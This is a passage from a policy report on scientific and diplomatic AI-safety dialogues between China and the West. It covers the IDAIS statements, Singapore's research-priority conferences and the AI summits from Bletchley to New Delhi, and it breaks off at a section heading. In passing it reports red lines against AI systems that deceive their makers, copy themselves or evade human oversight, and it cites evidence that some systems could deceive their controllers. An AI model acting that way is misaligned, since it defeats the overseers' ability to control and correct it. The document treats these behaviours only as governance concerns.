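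Comparing the two London texts supports this. The English version ends by warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which looks like a translator's error that no Chinese signatory caught. Other differences may be deliberate. The English version asks leading countries to develop "domestic" capacity to evaluate models. For "domestic", the Chinese uses *zizhu*, a word for acting independently that Chinese leaders also use when discussing technological self-reliance. The Chinese version also asks states to commit to working together on prevention, while the English asks them to commit to prevention itself.

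The demands are no weaker in the Chinese translations than in the English. In the 2023 statement, the English version says developers "should" show regulators that their most advanced systems will not cross certain red lines, while the Chinese version says they "must" and adds that developers need the regulator's approval.

### The five sessions

The organisers' guide that Heide co-wrote recommends neutral ground. It came out on the same day as the first IDAIS statement, less than five months before the second session took place in Beijing.

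The numbers below come from the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which cover the first four sessions. Signatories are grouped by institution rather than nationality, except that Fu Ying, who is listed without an institution, is counted among the Chinese.

| Session | Local partner | Chinese signatories | Other signatories | Strongest demand |
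|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation | 4 of 19: senior scientists | Mostly North American and British academics; an OECD official | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | 13 of 24: scientists, Fu Ying, four business figures | Academics; the head of Singapore's AI safety institute | No development of systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers or help build weapons of mass destruction |
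| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 11 of 31: mostly scientists; Fu Ying | Academics, a former Irish president, an Anthropic researcher, a Singaporean official | Emergency preparedness agreements, with penalties such as loss of market access |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 of 32: scientists, Fu Ying, state-institute staff, two company figures | Academics, an Anthropic researcher, heads of safety nonprofits | Red lines that countries can verify, backed by an international body |
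| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao and Zhang among them | Bengio and Russell among them | Legally binding thresholds for testing models before release and delaying dangerous ones |

The Venice figure is slightly uncertain because an IDAIS page on FAR.AI's website also marks Zhang and Dawn Song of Berkeley as Venice signatories, which would make it 12 Chinese signatories out of 33.

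### Did the demands change with the place?

The scientists asked for at least as much in China as in Europe. At Ditchley Park they called for red lines without defining them precisely. In Beijing they listed specific red lines, and warned in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* that AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes." They called the list incomplete and promised to add to it at later dialogues.

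They took the same position outside China. In Venice they said that developers should have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those drawn in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for independent audits and research into verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer or a state is telling the truth about safety. In Shanghai the scientists asked for red lines that countries could verify. By then there was new evidence that some AI systems could deceive the people trying to control them.

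The Venice meeting produced one demand that might have been awkward at a meeting in Beijing. The text in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, says that states could enforce safety practices by "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards." Chinese critics fear such conditions if the standards turn out to be American. Eleven or twelve people from Chinese institutions still signed the text. They might have objected in Beijing, where officials were waiting to hear the result, but no public evidence suggests this.

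The London statement differs most from the others, probably because of its date. By April 2026, AI systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The scientists expected criminals and terrorists with few resources to have some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They therefore concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a future problem. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, give trusted defenders early access to new models, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. Attacks by non-state actors are also a suitable subject for a mixed group, since neither country has to accuse the other.

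### Did the Chinese signatures change?

People from Chinese institutions made up half of the signatories in the two Chinese cities (28 of 56) and 30% at Ditchley Park and Venice (15 of 50). Holding the dialogue in China seems to increase Chinese participation, but by less than these percentages suggest. When the dialogue moved from Beijing to Venice, the number of Chinese signatories fell only from 13 to 11. Their share fell much further because the number of other signatories rose from 11 to 20, including five who worked for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI.

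The number of Chinese signatories from companies changed more noticeably. Nobody listed as working for a Chinese company signed at Ditchley Park. In Beijing the signatories included the chief executives of Zhipu AI, a leading developer of large models, and of the security firm RealAI, as well as Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. ByteDance had stayed away from the Shaikh Group's talks in Geneva the previous year. In Venice the only signatory from a Chinese company was Zhipu's chief scientist, who is also a Tsinghua professor. An executive can more easily spare a day across town than a week in Italy, so convenience may explain all of these differences.

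Meeting in China also gave the scientists easier access to Chinese officials than a neutral city could. After the Beijing session, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024)). They held similar meetings after the Shanghai session, which ended the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. In Venice, their audience was a group of policymakers and other experts, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

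Five sessions are far too few to show that the location caused any of these differences. The topic, the partner and much of the guest list changed each time, and the project was growing. Ditchley Park may have had few Chinese signatories because it came first, before the organisers knew many people in China. None of the sessions took place in a neutral country like Switzerland, so the series can't show how a neutral host would have compared.

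### The case for co-convening

Co-convening lets Chinese participants help set the agenda. This answers Cai Cuihong's objection to American-defined frameworks better than a neutral venue can. Yao, China's most decorated computer scientist, has repeatedly signed statements about losing control of AI, which makes it harder to dismiss that fear as an American invention.

Chinese authorship also makes it easier for Chinese institutions to present the result as their own. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published by Tsinghua IIIS, which Yao heads, puts the university's experts first in its headline. Zhang's institute published the whole statement in both languages. A Chinese state university seems very unlikely to do this for a text that a Washington think tank had written and then invited Chinese guests to endorse.

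Some of the demands also fit Chinese concerns, although it isn't clear who suggested them. The London statement calls for each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, and the Venice statement calls for developers to answer to their own country's authorities, so neither would make American test results binding on China.

Chinese signatories have accepted demands that could hurt Chinese companies too. The London statement says that delays before release matter especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. At Ditchley Park, Yao and Zhang had already agreed that governments should register powerful models, including open-source copies, and monitor large data centres. Three years later, Li Yuhua treated such monitoring as part of an American trap.

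Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites the Beijing session as evidence that exchanges led by scientists can continue despite geopolitical rivalry. The Beijing signatories recalled in their statement that scientists and governments helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

However, the scientists avoided export controls on chips, the subject that derailed the official talks in Geneva. Neither the Ditchley Park statement nor the London one mentions them. Leaving them out was sensible for a group of computer scientists, who have no power over American trade policy, but it means they reached agreement without addressing the main Chinese grievance. Co-convening can remove the suspicion that foreigners wrote the agenda, but not the suspicion that comes from chip controls.

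Chinese and Western scientists don't always need a meeting to write together, either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reported on both the Ditchley Park dialogue and a separate article by prominent Chinese and Western scientists. The article also showed agreement on the risks of frontier AI and on policies to reduce them.

### The same people each time?

One complaint about these dialogues is that the same safety-minded scientists attend every session and agree with each other. The signatory lists partly support this. Six people signed all four of the statements above that have published lists: Yao, Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who studies AI governance, signed the last three.

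But there has been plenty of turnover around this core. The four lists contain 58 different people, 25 of them from Chinese institutions, and 14 of those 25 signed only once. More than half of the Chinese signatories in Shanghai were new. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to balance returning participants, who build stronger relationships, with newcomers, who widen the network.

Selection is a more serious problem than repetition. The same guide advises organisers to choose people who are "keen to work with others to improve AI safety". This is reasonable if the aim is a productive meeting, but it makes the consensus less surprising. A Chinese engineer who considers loss of control a Western scare story is unlikely to be invited, and probably wouldn't sign if he were. The growing number of Chinese signatures therefore shows that the organisers have found more people who share their concerns,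 but it can't show that anyone has stopped being suspicious.

### Do they speak for Beijing?

None of the Chinese signatories can commit the government to anything. Their views may also differ from officials' views. At the Geneva talks, two months after the Beijing scientists proposed red lines for self-copying and deceptive systems, Chinese diplomats dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

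Yet several of the Chinese participants, besides the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, are close to the state. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, which had sent officials to Geneva. Guest and colleagues describe BAAI as a quasi-government organisation with funding from the central government and the city of Beijing. They expect Chinese participants in such dialogues to have closer government ties than Americans do, and warn that these ties may limit what the Chinese can say. A signature from the head of BAAI therefore at least suggests that the subject was politically safe.

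A missing signature is harder to interpret. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the session that his laboratory co-hosted but did not sign, although two of his researchers did. He may have preferred not to commit a state laboratory to the text, but BAAI's leaders were willing to sign in Beijing.

The leading Chinese scientists in these dialogues are better understood as "policy entrepreneurs", the term Singer uses in a 2025 account of China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. He traces the new body to their years of effort, which began when a small group of Chinese scientists became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. They took part in the international debate while building their position at home. On this view they are lobbying Beijing, with some success, and foreign colleagues are useful to them because an international consensus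 strengthens their case.

The Western scientists represent Washington even less. Many of them work in Canada or Britain, and the organisers' accounts mention presentations to senior officials in China but none to their American counterparts. No session has taken place in the United States. The dialogue has done more to reach the Chinese government than the American one.

### A Western organiser

The hardest objection to answer is that the organising body is Western. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes the forum as an American nonprofit, and its donors are mostly American. Chinese institutions co-hosted only the two sessions in China, and the institutional partners at Ditchley Park, Venice and London were all Western. At those three meetings, Yao and Zhang provided the Chinese side of the co-convening as individuals. By contrast, a Chinese institution has shared control of every round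 of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, wherever it was held.

Whoever runs the office between meetings has a good deal of influence. The staff contact the guests, prepare the background papers and probably write the first drafts, in English. Yao and Zhang have a strong veto, because they could refuse to sign a text they disliked and the loss of their names would ruin the project. But that veto gives them less influence over the text than a say in the first draft would.

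The forum has taken some steps to reduce the problem. It takes no money from AI developers, according to IDAIS, although an Anthropic researcher signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and a critic of Anthropic in Beijing could hold that against the statements. The forum has also hired Yawen Duan, who previously managed safety research at Concordia AI in Beijing and led work on a risk management framework published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Duan is recruiting fellows with native or bilingual Chinese, according to *Safe AI Forum*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One proposed project is to work out how Chinese and Western institutions could recognise each other's safety tests, which would suit Cai's demand for compatible methods without a single national standard.

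A fuller answer would be to give a Chinese institution a permanent half-share in running the series. The Chinese side could then prepare drafts and propose guests even when the meeting is in Europe. But this might make the dialogue harder to defend in Washington, and Chinese scientists might have less freedom if an institution had to approve each text. The present arrangement gives them some independence from both governments, and they may prefer it.

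### Traces in Chinese official texts

The organisers say Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in Beijing. Both this claim and Zhang's remark that China's government had used the statements come from interested parties, and neither cites a document.

The timing of some Chinese policy is at least consistent with what they say. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing session, a Chinese standards body issued the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted its "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". These risks had been much less prominent in the Chinese documents Siddiqui and colleagues collected that April. But the Chinese government had other reasons to pay attention to them. Models were improving quickly, and China had signed the declaration at Britain's AI summit in November 2023.

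Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that the scientists' statements influenced Chinese officials. Officials used the term "red line" for many subjects long before the scientists applied it to AI. Xi's call in July 2026 to keep AI under human control resembles the statements, but China had already called for much the same in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the month of the first dialogue. Yao and Zhang may just as easily have brought wording already familiar in China into the statements.

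The more specific demands have had less visible success. The Ditchley Park signatories wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a forum Concordia AI held in Shanghai, one speaker who also wanted clear red lines asked for only 10%. On open models, Xi's priorities differ from the scientists'. In the speech printed by People's Daily (2026), he made pursuing openness and innovation the first of his four points and encouraged countries to share open-source technology. Three months earlier, Yao and Zhang had signed a statement asking governments to delay the release of the most dangerous open models.

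## Singapore as a host

The four scientists who convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety have never held a session in a neutral country. All four also sit on the steering committee of a conference that Singapore's government organises. American and Chinese researchers at that conference have twice agreed on a list of research problems in AI safety. The conference is therefore better evidence than the dialogues of what a neutral government can add.

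### Why people propose Singapore

Singapore has often hosted talks between rivals. Xi Jinping met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in 2015, and Trump met Kim Jong Un there in 2018. American and Chinese defence ministers have also held talks alongside the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in the city. In his RSIS commentary on the Geneva talks, Manoj Harjani wrote of Singapore's "traditional role as a trusted and substantive interlocutor" on AI governance. Harjani works for a Singaporean institute, but the organisers' guide by Guest and colleagues also suggests the city as neutral ground.

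Singapore's officials work with both the United States and China on AI rules. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) that Singapore and the United States had made their AI governance frameworks interoperable. Jake Sullivan and Seth Center chaired the American side of the Washington dialogue where this was announced, and Center later helped lead the American delegation in Geneva. Singapore began a digital policy dialogue with China in June 2024 and held a second round in Chongqing in September 2025, according to BABL AI's *Singapore and China Enhance Cooperation on Data Flows and AI Governance* (2024, later updated).

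Yew reported in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (November 2026) that a Singaporean agency and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) had finished mapping their AI frameworks against each other. Such a mapping matches the requirements in one framework to those in the other, so a company that already meets one can see what else it must do to meet the other. It doesn't oblige either country to accept the other's tests. Cai Cuihong called for a similar arrangement, with compatible methods but no single national standard.

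Singapore also has practical advantages. It has had an AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University since 2024, so it can supply technical staff as well as a venue. Ang (2026) reported in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that companies from both countries already have people there.

The government is open about what it hopes to gain. At the 2026 conference, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore could not outspend the largest investors in AI and would instead attract companies and researchers through trust. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). The motive is commercial, but guests know it in advance, and it doesn't depend on either the United States or China winning.

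### The conference of April 2025

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, convened the conference on 26 April 2025 with the digital ministry's support. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, the one-day conference drew on questions from an earlier conference in 2023 and on the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. ICLR, a major academic conference on machine learning, was meeting in Singapore the same week, so many of the researchers had another reason to be in the city.

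Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the event, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit that February had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety. "The Singapore government was clever to say yes, there is an agreement," he said. Euronews also reported that "leaders" from the 11 countries attended, which overstates how official the event was. Most contributors were researchers taking part in their individual capacities. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes contributed, but nobody from the American one did.

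Eight scientists formed the planning committee. Three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua (Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang), two at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, and one in Singapore. The list of contributors published by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, shows who else came from the two countries:

- From American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.
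- From American universities: MIT, Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.
- From China: Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI.

Tsinghua had eight people on the list, more than any other institution. One of them, Dong Ting, has argued that powerful countries define AI risk to suit themselves. None of China's big AI companies appears on the list. As in the Shaikh Group's 2023 talks, the Americans included people who build frontier models, while the Chinese were mostly academics.

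### How the scientists wrote the Consensus

The planning committee prepared a draft before the conference, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* and on lists of research priorities. It sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times after written comments and discussion in person, aiming to keep the points on which most of the researchers agreed. The result, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out on 8 May, less than two weeks after the meeting.

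This was an efficient way to get a text from 100 people, but it gave the drafters considerable influence. Of the five people who coordinated the writing, two worked at MIT, two at IMDA and one at Mila. The companies and government bodies whose research agendas they drew on (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American standards agency NIST) were all American or British. Xue and Zhang could object to anything in the draft, but even with a neutral host, most other Chinese participants commented on a text that others had started.

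The drafters in Singapore also had to handle terms that people define differently, a problem that had led the Brookings–Tsinghua teams to write separate definitions. They instead included a single table of terms and stated that the definitions applied only within the document, so nobody had to give up a preferred meaning of "control" or "alignment" to support the text. This approach is sufficient for a research agenda, but a treaty would need more.

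### Research problems instead of rules

Song and colleagues divide the research into assessing AI systems, building them and controlling them after release. They ask how to do each of these, but not who should have the power to require it.

Assessment means measuring how severe and how likely a harm is. One problem is that a model's results on standard tests are often a poor predictor of its behaviour in the real world. Another is how to let outside auditors examine a model thoroughly without exposing trade secrets or making the model easier to steal. Solving this second problem would partly meet Cai's demand that safety evaluations not become a pretext for inspecting Chinese models' weights. The Consensus does not specify which country's auditors would examine the models.

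Building, which the document calls "development", covers three tasks from ordinary safety engineering: specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves, as well as tracking AI systems across society and preparing institutions for the changes they cause. Again, engineers in Beijing and San Francisco could both work on these questions without agreeing on who may order a company to switch off its model.

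The division helped organise the text, but the rule that policy research was out of scope probably did more to keep it uncontroversial. Without that rule, a proposal for compulsory licences could easily have fitted under assessment. The rule also affected the treatment of red lines. The scientists' dialogue in Beijing had demanded them, while the Singapore Consensus lists "technical 'red lines'" as something researchers should learn to define and measure.

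The drafters also argued that rivals should cooperate. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. Song and colleagues call the equivalent subjects in AI "areas of mutual interest". They include methods for evaluating risks, thresholds for when a risk becomes unacceptable, and some ways of verifying what a developer has done. Sharing this work should give a competitor little advantage.

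The argument is plausible for incident reports and testing methods but weaker for aircraft-style cooperation as a whole. Boeing and Airbus need approval from regulators on both sides of the Atlantic, who have recognised much of each other's work for decades. American and Chinese AI developers have no such arrangement. The analogy also omits the military value of frontier AI, which is a large part of why Washington restricts chip exports.

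### The 2026 edition

The organisers held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026 and published a new edition that summer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists considerably more Chinese participants in influential positions.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Planning or steering committee members from Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
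| Writing coordinators from Chinese institutions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| Chinese companies among contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Leading American AI companies among contributors | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Main parts | Assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |

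Concordia AI of Beijing supplied one of the three lead writers and joined the secretariat alongside IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, the American campaign group that Tegmark leads. Singapore's government issues the invitations as a neutral host, while an American and a Chinese organisation co-convene and both work on the text.

The most striking change is the Chinese companies new to the list. One of them, Huawei, is under American sanctions that would complicate any comparable meeting in California. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which make some of the best-known Chinese models, are still not on the list. Both conferences were in Singapore, so the venue cannot explain why the new companies came in 2026 and not in 2025. Concordia's larger role may have helped, and so may the new emphasis on AI agents, which these companies were selling.

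Zhou Bowen, who did not sign the scientists' statement in Shanghai, is also on the steering committee. As the director of a state-backed laboratory, he may find it easier to support a research agenda than a set of demands on governments.

The text became more practical. After a year of growing misuse, the organisers made "societal resilience" a fourth part, covering how society can withstand failures that developers do not prevent. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. "Least privilege", for example, means that a company gives an agent access only to the systems it needs for its task, and "interruptibility" means that a person must be able to stop it. For each principle, the report compares existing guidance in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. It therefore treats Chinese rules, like American ones, as a source of practice, which Chinese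 critics say Western-led standards rarely do.

The scientists took a milder position on open-weight models than the London dialogue, which a month earlier had called for delaying the release of dangerous ones. In the Singapore text, they called for research into testing open-weight models for deliberate misuse before release and into safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Yao and Zhang were involved in both texts, so the difference probably comes from the Singapore rule against policy demands. Companies also took part, including Alibaba through one of its researchers, which gave the drafters another reason to follow the rule.

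Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the drawback of that rule. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better science will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use it. If they are right, some of the most urgent work is in the area the Consensus leaves out, where governments disagree most.

Singapore obtained a milder text than the scientists' dialogues did, but from a broader group. The dialogues reached stronger positions in Beijing and Shanghai, so the scientists did not need neutral ground to agree. But no published list from those sessions includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Employees of American laboratories would probably find it harder to get permission to travel to Beijing, and Huawei's would struggle to attend in the United States. Meeting in a third country may therefore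 have affected who came, although the modest text must also have made it easier for both groups to take part.

Little is publicly known about the funding. IMDA presumably paid for the conferences, since it organised them. Teo mentioned "offers of funding" for the research that the Consensus prioritises, but did not name the donors or an amount. A jointly funded project with American and Chinese laboratories would be better evidence of cooperation than another conference.

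### Nonprofits that chose Singapore

Foreign and Chinese organisers have tried to use Singapore's position on a much smaller scale. Yuanyuan Sun, a former machine-learning engineer, and Jeffery Wang, a former policy researcher at ByteDance in Beijing, set up AI Governance Exchange to connect Western and Chinese work on AI safety. In their appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding* (Sun, undated), the founders wrote, "We want to be Singapore based for neutrality." An existing American nonprofit could have received grants on the group's behalf, but that would have made the group American on paper.

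They also argued that a group in Singapore could do things that Chinese organisations such as Concordia found too sensitive, and that many American and Chinese researchers could not travel directly to each other's countries. The travel problem explained their urgency, since ICLR was about to bring both groups to Singapore in April 2025.

The budget shows that formal neutrality costs little. The founders asked for about $5,000 to register the organisation, including $1,500 for the legally required local director and $500 for a virtual office. They had been working remotely and drawing on their savings. They raised $12,365 of the $20,000 they wanted, enough for registration and perhaps a month in the city, but not for a regular dialogue. The page still lists the grant as active and reports no meetings or other results.

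Their programme was less neutral than their choice of location. The founders planned to send Chinese laboratories material such as the EU's code of practice, encourage them to adopt safety frameworks that met international standards, and demonstrate dangerous capabilities in ways that would impress Chinese policymakers. They also argued against relying on export controls alone. Even so, the plan was mostly for the West to persuade China, and a suspicious reader in Beijing might not care that the company was registered in Singapore.

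The Singapore AI Safety Hub has lasted longer and has a broader purpose. Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, took part in both conferences, and three colleagues joined him on the contributor list in 2026. According to Teo, the hub was also working with IMDA and the UN Development Programme to connect the 2026 discussions with the UN's dialogue on AI governance. The hub has worked alongside a government conference, so it did not have to draw Americans and Chinese to Singapore on its own.

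### Singapore's ties to Washington

Singapore is a close military partner of the United States, though not a treaty ally. It lets American forces use its air and naval bases under an agreement that dates from 1990 and runs until 2035. It is buying American F-35 fighters and trains many of its pilots in the United States. It also holds exercises with the Chinese armed forces, but its military ties with China are much less extensive.

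On AI safety, too, Singapore's closest institutional ties have been with Western governments. It was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not a member. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test of a model. Singapore has compared documents with CAICT, but that requires less trust than testing a model together.

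The American government has also been pressing its partners to choose sides. Singapore took part in the first summit of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains, and its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that it was cooperating "on the basis of mutual benefit". In August 2026, CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reported on a draft American letter that described signing the coalition's declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". A month later, Singapore was considering an invitation to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)). If Singapore has to pick a side, it will find it much harder to present itself as a host for both countries.

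Chip controls are a more immediate difficulty. The American rules of November 2026 list Singapore among countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips will reach China, and exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore. Garekar (2026) reports in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* that American officials are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told reporters that Washington needs to know where a chip is and "who can use it from the other side of the world".

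Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded by offering to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use the chips (CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026)). He made the offer public on 18 November, at the start of a visit to China, and three days later told reporters in Beijing that Singapore wanted to remain open to both American and Chinese technology. Wong may be able to keep both promises for commercial products such as driverless cars, but Singapore is now helping to enforce the chip controls that add to Chinese suspicion.

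Chinese opinions of Singapore are mixed, and the harshest have been about security rather than AI. In 2016 the *Global Times* accused Singapore of pushing for stronger language on the South China Sea at a summit of non-aligned countries, which Singapore's ambassador denied. Later that year, Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and kept them for two months. Relations have improved greatly since then. Yew reported, citing Singapore's foreign ministry, that Premier Li Qiang joined Wong in welcoming the work with CAICT. The presence of CAICT and Huawei at the 2026 conference is better evidence of this improvement than official courtesies, since either could easily have stayed away.

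Neither the US nor China treats Singapore as fully neutral, but both accept it as a host for technical work. That may be enough for a scientific conference. Official negotiators would have more to lose than scientists if the host passed on what it learned, and China might examine Singapore's military ties with the US more closely before agreeing to send negotiators there.

### No official AI talks so far

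As of early December 2026, the two governments do not appear to have held official AI negotiations in Singapore. Their negotiators discussed an alert system in September at a meeting between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok place that meeting at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase.

Singapore's leaders have not publicly offered to host such talks either, as far as their main proposals of 2026 show. They have focused on arrangements that would include many countries. In September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that governments should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty to which they could add detailed rules later (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to halt AI development, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake.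 He also wanted every state to have a say, which a private negotiation between Washington and Beijing would not provide.

Wong made a more practical proposal the following month. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a trial in which interested countries would agree on categories of AI incident and what information to share about each. They would also report near misses, as airlines do, and test secure ways of exchanging the information before considering a wider system.

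The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create needs similar definitions. If the two governments wanted experts to work these out away from summit politics, Singapore would be a sensible host, since it has already brought together many of the relevant scientists and companies. It will also chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027 and host its summits, which senior American and Chinese officials normally attend.

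## AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Singapore's conferences brought together scientists rather than ministers. Governments have held their own AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. At each of the first four, the host invited the guests, led work on a text and asked other governments to endorse it. The endorsements are a rough test of how much a host's relations with Washington and Beijing matter.

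### China at Bletchley Park

Britain, a close American ally, invited China to the first summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023. The former prime minister Liz Truss urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies instead. The dispute came soon after newspapers reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, a case that prosecutors dropped two years later. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

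As a compromise, he invited China to only part of the event. On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke in the opening session. Wu said that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. The guest list also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent.

On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller session with allied and friendly governments and the leading Western AI companies. They agreed that governments should help test frontier models before and after release. Britain's published list of participants in that session does not include China.

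China did sign the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but committed its signatories to little beyond building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and continuing to meet. China's signature was a poor guide to what its officials were willing to discuss in Geneva six months later.

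An American ally could therefore host a summit on extreme risks and still get a Chinese signature. But Chinese critics could fairly complain that China had helped endorse a general warning, while on the second day a group without China discussed who would test the models. This is close to the arrangement that Cai Cuihong rejects.

Bletchley also led Britain to commission the *International AI Safety Report*. About 30 governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise on it. The report was probably more useful to later US–China talks than the declaration, since Chinese foreign policy scholars and the organisers of the Singapore conference have drawn on it.

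### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit together. France hosted the third, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth.

| Summit | China | United States | Reasons for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended the ministers' meeting but not the leaders' session; signed neither text | Took part in both and signed both texts | China does not seem to have explained publicly |
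| Paris, February 2025 | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended; China signed | Vice-President JD Vance attended; did not sign | Vance criticised "excessive regulation" in his speech, but Washington gave no detailed objection to the text |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sent no leader of Zhang's rank; signed | Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the delegation; signed | Neither refused |

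At the Seoul summit in May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met by video on the first day, without China. Ministers from a larger group met on the second day, eight days after the American and Chinese delegations had argued in Geneva. The ministers' statement went further than Bletchley's by proposing that governments identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example because the model could help someone build a chemical weapon or could evade human oversight. China declined to sign, perhaps because it objected to that detail or to joining a process whose leaders had met without it. The Chinese company Zhipu did sign a separate set of safety commitments with American and other developers. The summit is easy to confuse with a conference on military AI held in Seoul that September, where China also declined to sign.

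In Paris, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. With a Chinese vice-premier among the guests, he also warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on the technology. Britain also refused to sign, but its objection was that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

By the New Delhi summit, the official programme gave little space to extreme risks. The nonprofit AI Safety Connect covered them at its own events that week. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), its panel included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The listed speakers included no serving American or Chinese official. The sponsors included the Future of Life Institute and the Minderoo Foundation,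 which also helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

### The host, the agenda and the White House

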